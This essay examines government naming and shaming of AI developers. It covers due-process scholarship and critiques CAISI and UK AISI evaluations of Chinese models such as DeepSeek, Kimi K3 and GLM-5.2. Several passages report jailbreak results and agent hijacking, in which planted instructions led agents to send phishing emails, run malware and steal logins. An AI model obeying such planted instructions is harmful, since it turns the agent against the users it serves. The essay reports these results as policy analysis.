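# Regulatory naming and shaming of AI developers and the due process it requires

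## What it means for a government to name and shame an AI developer

Naming and shaming is a way of regulating companies through their reputations. A government body publishes something damaging about a company by name, at least partly to change how that company or others like it behave. Regulators of food, securities and workplace safety have done this for decades. The practice is newer for AI developers, and the government bodies closest to the technology mostly test it rather than enforce rules.

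Naming and shaming is adverse publicity that an agency uses to try to change someone's conduct. The usual definition of adverse publicity comes from Recommendation 73-1, *Adverse Agency Publicity* (1973), issued by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. It covers "statements made by an agency or its personnel" that "invite public attention to an agency's action or policy" and that "may adversely affect persons identified therein". The definition does not depend on the agency's intention, so a warning about poisoned soup counts even if the agency wishes the soup maker no harm. Merely opening files to the public does not count, because the agency has not drawn attention to anything.

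The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) thought agencies often needed adverse publicity to warn of a danger when nothing else would work as well. It objected to publicity that was wrong, misleading, excessive or outside the agency's purposes, and it proposed procedures for agencies to follow when issuing adverse publicity.

### The developers and the government testers

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In a model evaluation, testers give a model a set of tasks or requests and score its responses to measure what it can do or how well its safeguards hold. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a nerve agent or breaking into a bank's computers. A jailbreak is an input that gets around the refusal, for example by presenting the request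 as a scene in a novel. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, including to change the safeguards.

The two government bodies that matter most here are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models for the British government, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests them for the US Commerce Department and has no power to punish anyone. By late 2026, CAISI's acronym had become CAISSI. FedScoop used the new form in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), a report on a chemistry-risk test. NIST, the unit's parent agency, also used it in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a request for comments on draft guidance.

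The American arrangements were not very open at that point. In early November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described a tiny unit with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had finalized in August a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but had not released it.

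### Why a press release can cost more than a fine

A damaging announcement about a company reaches people who are deciding whether to buy from it, invest in it, sign a contract with it or work there. The company's reputational penalty is what it loses because these people trust it less, not counting fines and compensation. A fine is a known sum, but no official sets the size of a reputational penalty.

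*Publicity, punishment and protection* (Cartwright, 2012), a study of British consumer law, gives the standard economic account of deterrence. A trader who cares only about profit obeys the law when *pD* > *U*, where *p* is the chance of conviction as the trader sees it, *D* is the cost of conviction and *U* is the gain from breaking the rule. The fine is only part of *D*. Suppose a firm sees a one-in-ten chance of conviction and a fine of £1 million. The fine alone will deter it from violations worth less than £100,000. If the announcement of the conviction would also cost it £9 million in lost business, the same fine will deter it from violations worth less than £1 million.

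*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) found a ratio close to that one when it measured how British firms' market value changed after financial regulators penalized them. British cases were suitable because each produced a single public announcement with full details of the penalty. Reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines, but they were associated only with misconduct that had harmed customers or investors, not third parties. Much of what government testers look for in AI, such as help with weapons or hacking, would mostly hurt people who have never done business with the developer, so the ninefold figure may be far too high for such cases.

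Publicity can also lower share prices when there is no fine. *The Effect of FDA Advisories on Branded Pharmaceutical Firms' Valuations* found average falls of 3% in three days and 11% in five after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued advisories about firms' drugs. Some of that fall presumably reflects lower expected sales rather than damage to the firm's reputation, though shareholders lose money either way. Companies seem to know the risk. Cartwright cites survey research for the UK's Office of Fair Trading in which 89% of respondents agreed that the threat of bad publicity for breaking consumer law mattered as much as any financial penalty, although the survey recorded traders' opinions rather than their behaviour.

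### Informing, warning and punishing

Ernest Gellhorn, a law professor at the University of Virginia, wrote *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies* (1973), the study behind Recommendation 73-1. He interviewed agency staff and people affected by the publicity, reviewed press releases and attended news conferences. He sorted the publicity by purpose. Some of it is meant to inform the public or warn of a danger, and harm to the company is a side effect. Some is meant to punish, whether by penalizing a violator, deterring others or pushing the company into a settlement. One press release can do both. Gellhorn thought that publicity meant only as punishment was harder to justify, because it damages the company without warning the public.

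Gellhorn's best-known example of a warning is Bon Vivant, a small family-owned soup company. In July 1971 a New York man died of botulism after eating its vichyssoise. The FDA recalled the 6,444 cans from that batch, then found suspect cans among the company's other products and recalled everything. Bon Vivant filed for bankruptcy within a month of the announcement. Only five cans, all from the original batch, turned out to contain the toxin. When Campbell found the same toxin in one of its own soups that August, it started a recall itself, the FDA praised its cooperation, and the company suffered little. To critics, the FDA seemed to be making an example of a small firm. The FDA replied that Bon Vivant's records were so unreliable that inspectors could not tell which cans were safe, and Gellhorn found this persuasive.

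He cited the Cost of Living Council as an example of punishment. This federal body used publicity to hold companies to a policy of limiting dividends, even though the law set no penalty for breaking it.

The two agencies had quite different aims, but Gellhorn's central observation was that the aim makes no difference to the company, which suffers a loss "without articulated standards or safeguards" either way. Before an agency issues a formal order, it ordinarily has to tell the company what it proposes and offer a hearing, and it often has to explain its decision. Lawyers call this due process: a government that is about to harm someone's protected interests must say so, listen to the answer and let somebody impartial decide. Gellhorn found that a company named in a press release usually had only the official's common sense and good will to protect it, and that no court could undo the effects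 afterwards. He also worried that an agency that gets its way through publicity is using a punishment the legislature never approved, and may never test its legal theories in court.

Gellhorn's closest case to AI testing is the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking. The Public Health Service, which sponsored it, had no law enforcement duties and meant only to inform, but cigarette sales slumped anyway. Gellhorn objected to how the report was promoted, not to its aims, and he noted that the tobacco industry had been able to submit evidence and even influence who sat on the committee. The committee had reviewed existing studies and run no experiments of its own, but it worked in theatrical secrecy and released the report on a Saturday, apparently to catch the Sunday papers, and much of the press took it for new science. A testing institute with no power to punish could oversell a benchmark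 score in the same way, and the damage would fall on one named company rather than a whole industry.

Recommendation 73-1 asked every agency to publish rules for its publicity. Nearly forty years later, law professor Nathan Cortez's *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies in the Internet Era* (2011) found that some agencies had adopted standards but most had not, and that neither Congress nor the courts had imposed any. The FDA and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, were the most notable exceptions. By then, tight budgets had made publicity more attractive than formal enforcement, social media had given agencies more outlets and readers more chances to misunderstand a short message, and markets reacted faster. According to Cortez's summary of the research, share prices could plunge on news of a preliminary investigation that had not yet uncovered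 any wrongdoing.

### The defence of regulatory shaming

Gellhorn and Cortez treated publicity as a power that needs restraint, while Sharon Yadin, an Israeli legal scholar, has argued for using it. Her *Regulatory Shaming* (2019) named the practice and defined it, roughly, as an agency publishing negative information about a private company to serve a public goal. The company need not have broken any law. One of her examples is the US rule that makes public companies disclose how much more their chief executive earns than their median employee, although no law caps the gap.

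She distinguishes shaming from disclosure by the amount of condemnation in the message. A label that lists the grams of trans fat in a snack is disclosure, while a government ranking of food makers by trans fat, with a statement condemning those at the bottom, is shaming. Many publications fall between the two, and agencies tend to describe them all as transparency.

In Yadin's account, shaming works only if the message reaches the right audience, the audience agrees with it, and people then act on it in a way that hurts the company enough to change its behaviour. With AI, the audience may not agree. Some customers like a model that seldom refuses, and an official complaint about weak safeguards might even make the model more appealing to them.

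Yadin argues that shaming is cheaper and quicker than prosecutions and fines, that it is democratic because citizens decide for themselves whether and how to punish the company, and that it is more humane than shaming individuals because a corporation has no feelings to hurt. She concedes a good deal on the last two points, since members of the public are not bound by the rules that restrain officials, and damage to a company can also harm its managers and staff. She therefore wants agencies to be accurate and proportionate, to have a legal basis, and never to shame in retaliation. She later extended the argument to companies' contributions to climate change in *Fighting Climate Change through Shaming* (Yadin, 2023).

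She and Gellhorn disagree most about the low cost of naming and shaming. Fines and prosecutions are expensive largely because the agency has to investigate, hold hearings and defend its case, and Gellhorn worried about announcements made without those steps. An agency that investigated and heard the company out before every announcement would meet much of his objection but lose much of the saving.

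Private scorecards of AI models raise fewer of these problems, since their publishers lack the authority of the state and are subject to defamation law. Most existing scorecards are private. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further, complaining that AI safety claims rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select.

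### A measurement, a finding of fault and a breach of law

A government can publish three kinds of statement about an AI developer. An evaluation result is a measurement of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. An incident finding is an official conclusion about what happened in a harmful or dangerous event and who was responsible. A notice of noncompliance is an official statement that a named party has broken a specified rule.

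Suppose that a model obeys 60 of 100 harmful requests. The company, the attack and the rule in this table are all invented.

| Kind of publication | The same fact in that form | What the agency has to be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation result | "In our test, the model obeyed 60 of 100 harmful requests." | Which requests, which version of the model and what settings; that another tester would get much the same number |
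| Incident finding | "The company knew that its model obeyed 60 of 100 harmful requests and released it anyway. Its carelessness enabled the March attack on a hospital." | What happened in March; that the attacker used this model and that its help mattered; that a careful developer would have acted differently |
| Notice of noncompliance | "The model obeyed 60 of 100 harmful requests. The legal limit is 5, and the company is in breach." | That the rule was in force and covered this company; that the test was the one the rule requires |

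The measurement is the narrowest claim, but it still needs care. If the 100 requests were a random sample of all the harmful requests the agency cares about, the usual margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way. In practice, testers write or pick the requests, and a different set would give a different score. The score also depends on whether they used a jailbreak and how much effort they put into it. A score of 60 also means little without rival models' scores for comparison, because it looks terrible if they obey 5 requests and unremarkable if they obey 58.

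Benchmark results alone cannot show that a developer is to blame for an attack. A model that scores badly may have played no part in it, and a model that scores well may have been the attacker's main tool. If the model is open-weight, somebody else may have removed its safeguards after release, and investigators would have to decide how far the developer is responsible for that. To find a breach, a government also needs a rule that the developer broke. Without such a rule, a benchmark score of 60 out of 100, like a high executive pay ratio, is not illegal.

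Readers do not reliably distinguish a complaint from a ruling. In the early 1970s, the FTC printed a boxed notice on its press releases explaining the difference. Gellhorn looked at a random selection of the resulting news stories and found that they only occasionally included the notice.

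## Publishing bad test results

CAISI published at least six evaluations of named AI models between September 2025 and September 2026. All six covered models from Chinese companies, with two evaluations each for DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) and Z.ai (which makes GLM). CAISI cannot punish these companies, so any pressure on them has to come from the people who read the results.

### DeepSeek in 2025

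In the first evaluation, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), including some it had built privately with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced the results on 30 September 2025. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. Its lead was largest in software engineering and hacking, where it solved over 20% more tasks.

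The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI sent the models overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreak attached, and R1-0528, the most secure of the three, responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as sorting a user's email. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it reads. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow such instructions. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

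The jailbreak result is easy to interpret because CAISI gave both rates, and a gap that large is unlikely to be due to sampling error. The hijacking result is harder to interpret because the announcement includes only the ratio. A twelvefold difference could mean 60% against 5%, or 6% against 0.5%, and a business choosing a model would want to know which.

Results like these can help customers who cannot check for themselves. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes how an AI startup offered a prominent law school a licence that forbade any "test or review" of the product. The school got that clause removed, but only in last-minute negotiations.

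The DeepSeek announcement went well beyond warning customers. It also covered prices, the spread of Chinese models and the finding that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as American ones. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick added that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested models from only one foreign company, so its results could not support a claim about foreign AI in general. Yadin distinguishes shaming from disclosure by the amount of condemnation, and most of the condemnation here came from Lutnick rather than CAISI.

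### Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro

The next report, which CAISI published on 12 December 2025, was drier in tone. It covered Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI called the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40.0% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. It scored 93.1% on problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament, slightly ahead of GPT-5.

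CAISI described Kimi as "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. That seems a little ungenerous. Kimi led by about seven points on both mathematics tests and scored 50.5% to DeepSeek's 36.7% on CVE-Bench, one of the two hacking tests, though they tied on the other, Cybench. CAISI printed every score beside those of named American models, so readers can judge for themselves, but it gave no margins of error.

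Some of the report had little to do with safety. CAISI noted that people had downloaded Kimi K2 Thinking less than 5% as often as gpt-oss in the month after release. Publishing this may put off customers, but it doesn't warn anyone of a danger.

CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months.

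CAISI's estimate depends on turning many benchmark scores into one number. It does this with a method inspired by item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who answer questions of varying difficulty. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI then rescales the abilities so that 200 extra points triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800, give or take 28, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point lead multiplies the odds by about 13, so on a task where V4 Pro has a 50% chance of success, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. To express the gap in months, CAISI looked for an American model about as good as V4 Pro and found GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

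The obvious objection is that outsiders cannot rerun some of the tests that mattered most. Compare V4 Pro with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, one of the two models that it matched by DeepSeek's account. V4 Pro scored higher on four of CAISI's nine benchmarks and came within five points on two more. It fell far behind on only three:

| Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | Can outsiders check the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
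| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | No, the tasks are not public |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | No, the tasks are not public |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | Partly; CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from a subset of the tasks |

CAISI gives equal weight to five subjects, and to each benchmark within a subject. If those weights apply to the nine benchmarks that V4 Pro took, these three account for half its overall score.

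CAISI had good reasons for using private tests. Ho and colleagues list two standard problems with public benchmarks. Test questions leak into training data, which inflates scores, and models eventually do so well that a test no longer separates them. The second problem had plainly occurred in mathematics, where all four models in CAISI's table scored at least 90% on every test. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, while DeepSeek chose which ones to report. To check that it was running V4 Pro properly, CAISI first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores. I trust the direction of the result more than the figure of eight months.

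The cost comparison is open to a different objection. CAISI excluded American models that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (a word or part of a word). That left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, costing between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini across the seven. Because the method excludes expensive American models, it could never show that V4 Pro is dramatically cheaper than one of them.

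UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared V4 Pro with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 instead, because the two did about equally well on its hacking tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28. Both institutes may have calculated correctly, but a reader of the first evaluation would conclude that V4 Pro is slightly cheaper than its American competition, while a reader of the second would conclude that it costs about a forty-fifth as much.

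### Testing Kimi K3 fairly

CAISI disclosed more in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It named the American models, gave margins of error and quoted Z.ai's claims alongside CAISI's results. It also reported findings that favored Z.ai. GLM-5.2 refused most malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and none of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it. But it never refused when CAISI ran it as an agent on ten tasks that involved building real attacks. CAISI (2026) called the security results "mixed" on the summary page too, so people who read only that page still got a balanced account.

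The report on Kimi K3 was shorter and more hurried. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment with UK AISI on 23 July and labelled it preliminary. The two institutes found that Kimi K3 was well behind the latest American models at hacking but ahead of GLM-5.2, and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

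The two main tests were ExploitBench and The Last Ones. ExploitBench contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and the model has to turn each flaw into as powerful an attack as it can. Counting partial progress, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes, while the most capable models achieved it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

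**How certain the numbers are.** One success in ten attempts does not mean that the true success rate is 10%. An exact 95% interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. Call the true rate *r*. The lower end is the rate at which one or more successes in ten would happen only 2.5% of the time:

1 − (1 − *r*)^10 = 0.025, which gives *r* = 0.25%.

The upper end is the rate at which one success or none would happen only 2.5% of the time:

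(1 − *r*)^10 + 10*r*(1 − *r*)^9 = 0.025, which gives *r* = 44.5%.

For no successes in 41, the lower end is zero and the upper end is 8.6%, the value of *r* that solves (1 − *r*)^41 = 0.025. The same method works for the two best results that CAISI reported on the simulated network.

| Test | Successes | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, whole network attack | 1 of 10 | 0.25% to 44.5% |
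| Most capable models, whole network attack | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 26% to 88% and 35% to 93% |
| Kimi K3, running any code on ExploitBench | 0 of 41 | 0% to 8.6% |

Kimi K3's true success rate on the network attack might therefore be anywhere from one in 400 to nearly half, a range that overlaps with those of the best models. If two models were equally good, a gap at least as large as one success in ten versus six in ten would still occur about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The average number of steps is better evidence of a gap because it also uses information from failed attempts, but CAISI gave no margin of error for it.

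The ExploitBench result is much firmer, since 8.6% is far below the 49% that the most capable models averaged. But the interval treats the 41 flaws as a random sample of similar flaws, even though all of them are in one piece of software.

CAISI concluded from the single success that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks without human help. That conclusion was sensible, because one success is enough to show that something is possible. CAISI also warned that the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

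CAISI based Kimi K3's overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. The other models' scores drew on a wider range of tasks. CAISI disclosed this and gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error, but that margin only allows for luck on the 41 ExploitBench tasks, not for the possibility that Kimi K3 is better at other kinds of hacking.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, suggest that this matters. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, little more than half of Opus 4.8's 38.1%. On a separate set of hacking challenges, their scores were much closer, at 39.3% and 48.4%. An overall score based only on ExploitBench would have made GLM-5.2 look further behind than it was. The same could be true of Kimi K3, but nobody can tell from the joint report.

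The testers switched off the American companies' system-level safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, to measure the most the models could do. This is a reasonable way to compare underlying ability but a poor guide to which model would help a criminal more, because a criminal using the public version of an American model would face those filters. CAISI said clearly that the public versions had them, but a newspaper that reported only the ranking would still leave readers thinking that Kimi K3 was the less dangerous product.

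When CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards, it used the American models as the public gets them, which it had not done when testing abilities. It ran GLM-5.2 without extra filters, as someone who downloaded the weights might, and warned that Z.ai's own online service could give different results.

**Equal effort.** Even when every model gets the same budget, testers choose the instructions and software around it, and these can suit one model better than another. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. In its July study, UK AISI said it had probably underestimated open-weight models slightly because it had not tried to get the best out of each one. A company whose model scores badly will wonder whether the testers tried hard enough, and asking it for the best settings beforehand would remove much of that doubt.

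**Repeating the test.** Carnegie Mellon researchers published ExploitBench, so anyone with access to the model can run it. Outsiders cannot run The Last Ones, so Moonshot has to rely on the testers' account of the most dramatic finding, the completed network attack. NIST argues in its guidance on AI testing that evaluators should state the statistical model they use to analyze their results. CAISI does this for its overall scores, and it would help to do the same for the ten attempts on a simulated network.

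CAISI specified that it tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2's weights, apparently the one Z.ai serves to users. The Kimi K3 report identifies the model only by its name and release date, even though the testing came before the planned release of the weights.

CAISI updated the Kimi K3 page on 12 August without saying what had changed. It had also updated the DeepSeek announcement, the Kimi K2 Thinking page and the V4 Pro page, again giving only a new date. The changes may have been trivial. However, GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score was 21.4%, give or take 0.9, in CAISI's report on that model, and it is 24% on the Kimi K3 page. A rerun or a change in the set-up could explain the difference, but readers can't tell. A dated line describing each change would take almost no effort to add.

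### Whose names appear

In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish the results. CAISI is also responsible for assessing American models, and when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart published a joint test of one. Since then, its published evaluations have included American models mainly for comparison with Chinese models, which scored lower.

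The text of the Kimi K3 report names Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 but refers to their competitors as "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". The charts may not identify all of those competitors either, since one caption attributes each result to "the model(s) in question", which suggests that CAISI pooled some models there too.

Averaging the best American models makes the comparison harder to judge, because it hides how few models had completed the simulated network attack and whether any American model did worse than Kimi K3. CAISI reported that four publicly released closed-weight models had completed the attack before Kimi K3 did. By that measure, Kimi K3 had joined a small group ahead of all the models that had not.

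I doubt that CAISI meant to protect anyone's identity. Its GLM-5.2 report, published six days earlier, gives ExploitBench scores for Anthropic's Mythos Preview (57.2%), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (40.7%) and Opus 4.8. CAISI had also named the American models in its reports on DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking. Which companies it chooses to report on matters more. If a city published hygiene reports only for foreign-owned restaurants, every report might be accurate and diners would still get the wrong idea about the other restaurants.

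CAISI's other duties add to the suspicion. In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). NIST now lists the unit's tasks under its new name, in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. They include guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation and helping to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards. A body with those tasks is not an obviously impartial judge of Chinese products. But CAISI has also published results that helped Chinese companies, such as V4 Pro's lower costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking.

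CAISI does test American models, under voluntary agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. Some of what government testers find in American models becomes public through the developers' own documents. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed several weaknesses that UK AISI had discovered, but none that CAISI had. This may be partly because UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. A developer that announces its own weaknesses can also choose the wording and say how it has dealt with them, which DeepSeek and Moonshot could not do in CAISI's reports.

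Several testers examining the same model can partly make up for one tester's bias. CAISI published an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on 17 September 2026. Twelve days later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked on Claude. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai. On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation that found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai could dismiss a competitor's complaint more easily than similar findings from two governments.

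### Anonymous results and face recognition

At first, UK AISI published test results without naming the models or their developers. In May 2024 it reported that five publicly available models, identified only by colour names such as Red and Purple, were all highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. Policymakers could see how weak safeguards were across the industry, and no company risked having its score misread. But customers could not use the results to choose a model, and developers had little reason to fear losing business. The developer with the best safeguards also got no credit for them.

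By July 2026 UK AISI was naming both Chinese and American models. It found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on hacking tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and about as well on simulated networks as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured gaps of six to ten months. UK AISI explained the benefits of open-weight models as well as the risks, and presented the gap as the time defenders have to prepare. I think this is the better approach for a government institute, because it named everyone whose score mattered to the comparison and didn't gloat.

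NIST has a much longer record of named testing in face recognition. For more than two decades it has tested software from companies around the world, including Chinese ones. Developers submit their algorithms voluntarily, knowing that NIST will publish the results. NIST runs the algorithms on the same images, which the developers do not see, and reports each algorithm's error rates under its developer's name. A company that does badly can submit an improved version later.

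In 2019 NIST used this system to study 189 algorithms from 99 developers. Many of the algorithms falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, but the size of the difference varied widely between algorithms. Because NIST named them all, a police force or an airport could look for one with a small difference, whereas anonymous results would have cast suspicion on every supplier.

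Face recognition is easier to score than a language model's safeguards, because two photographs either show the same person or do not. Voluntary testing also lets companies opt out, and Amazon did not submit its already controversial software for the 2019 study. But NIST has for years named the developers it tests while keeping its test images secret, so CAISI's use of private benchmarks need not prevent it from treating companies alike.

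### The order to stop publishing

In June 2026, White House officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 9 June, citing unnamed sources, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed it. The officials were worried that people could use advanced models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would continue testing models internally.

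The government was implementing an order dated 2 June, which required the Treasury Secretary and the heads of two security agencies to create a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which does much of the government's electronic spying, would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

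Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser. Budd (2026) accepted the security concerns but asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that published results help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". The second argument only supports publishing results about Chinese platforms.

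CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July, a little over five weeks after the reported halt. The Kimi K3 report followed within a week and the GLM-5.3 report in September. The administration does not seem to have explained why publication resumed. The pause may have been brief because the reported instruction applied only while the order was being put into effect. Officials may also have exempted Chinese models, or Budd may have persuaded them. The earlier and later evaluations all concerned Chinese models, so the choice of models does not show which explanation is right.

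The unit therefore published some research between June and November, when ABC News reported that it had stopped. NIST's list also includes guidance that the unit issued under its new name. The latest assessment of a named model on the list is still that of GLM-5.3.

### Secret tests of American models

On 3 August the White House announced that it had completed the voluntary testing framework required by the June order. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would learn the details. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft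 were among those that reviewed the framework with officials.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

American companies can suffer bad publicity even when their test results are kept secret. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that made Anthropic withdraw Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days beforehand, but Transformer found that the results had little influence on the decision. The action against Anthropic was public, but outsiders could not check whether the tests justified it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that a secret process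 invites speculation about favouritism whichever way a decision goes. A company hurt by a published benchmark score can at least dispute the method.

There are strong reasons to keep some of this secret. A detailed report on how testers got a model to write an attack also shows others how to do it, and developers may need time to fix the weakness. Published test tasks can end up in training data and no longer give a valid measure of what a model can do. Tests built by the NSA might also reveal what it knows about breaking into computers.

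Even a test result published without details can help an attacker choose a tool. The Kimi K3 report disclosed that the model would attempt cyberattacks and that its safeguards did not stop it, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. A developer cannot add safeguards to copies of an open-weight model that people already have. But defenders also need the warning, and a skilled attacker could probably learn much the same by trying the model. This last argument is strong for a model already on sale but weaker for one that only a few companies can use.

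These reasons justify withholding tasks, attack methods and some results, but they are much weaker reasons for hiding which models the framework covers and what standard those models have to meet. The Cato Institute accepted that the government should protect details useful to attackers, but asked it to publish the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging one.

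## Incident findings, and whether naming makes developers report less

Governments learn about many AI incidents from incident reports, which are developers' own accounts of what happened. A government can download an open-weight model and test it without permission, but it can't as easily find out that a model misbehaved inside a company's own systems, because the developer holds the logs. If officials investigate an incident, they may then issue an incident finding. A law can keep the report secret and still let the government publish the finding.

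### What the incident laws let the public see

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require frontier developers to report serious incidents, but none requires the government to publish the developer's name.

| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report | Public-records requests | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt | Anonymised totals, yearly from 2027 |
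| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe that an incident occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Exempt | Anonymised totals, yearly from 2028, plus other safety information the office thinks relevant |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | 72 hours, as in New York | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General | Exempt | Anonymised totals, yearly from 2029 at the latest, plus other safety information the agency thinks relevant |
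| EU AI Act (duty since August 2025) | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No blanket exemption, but the Commission can refuse requests to protect commercial interests or investigations | No regular publication |

The three state laws also give a developer only 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

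An exemption from public-records law lets officials refuse a journalist's request, but it does not clearly stop them from naming a developer on their own initiative. California's yearly report may contain only "anonymized and aggregated information" about incidents, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's rules are looser. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) adds "any information that the office deems relevant to frontier model safety", with no requirement to anonymise it. Illinois has a similar clause. An official who wanted to name a developer might rely on it, provided the report revealed no trade secrets and did not endanger security.

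Anonymity may not hide much. Few companies train models large enough for these laws to cover, so if a yearly report counts one incident and newspapers covered one that year, readers will work out which company was involved.

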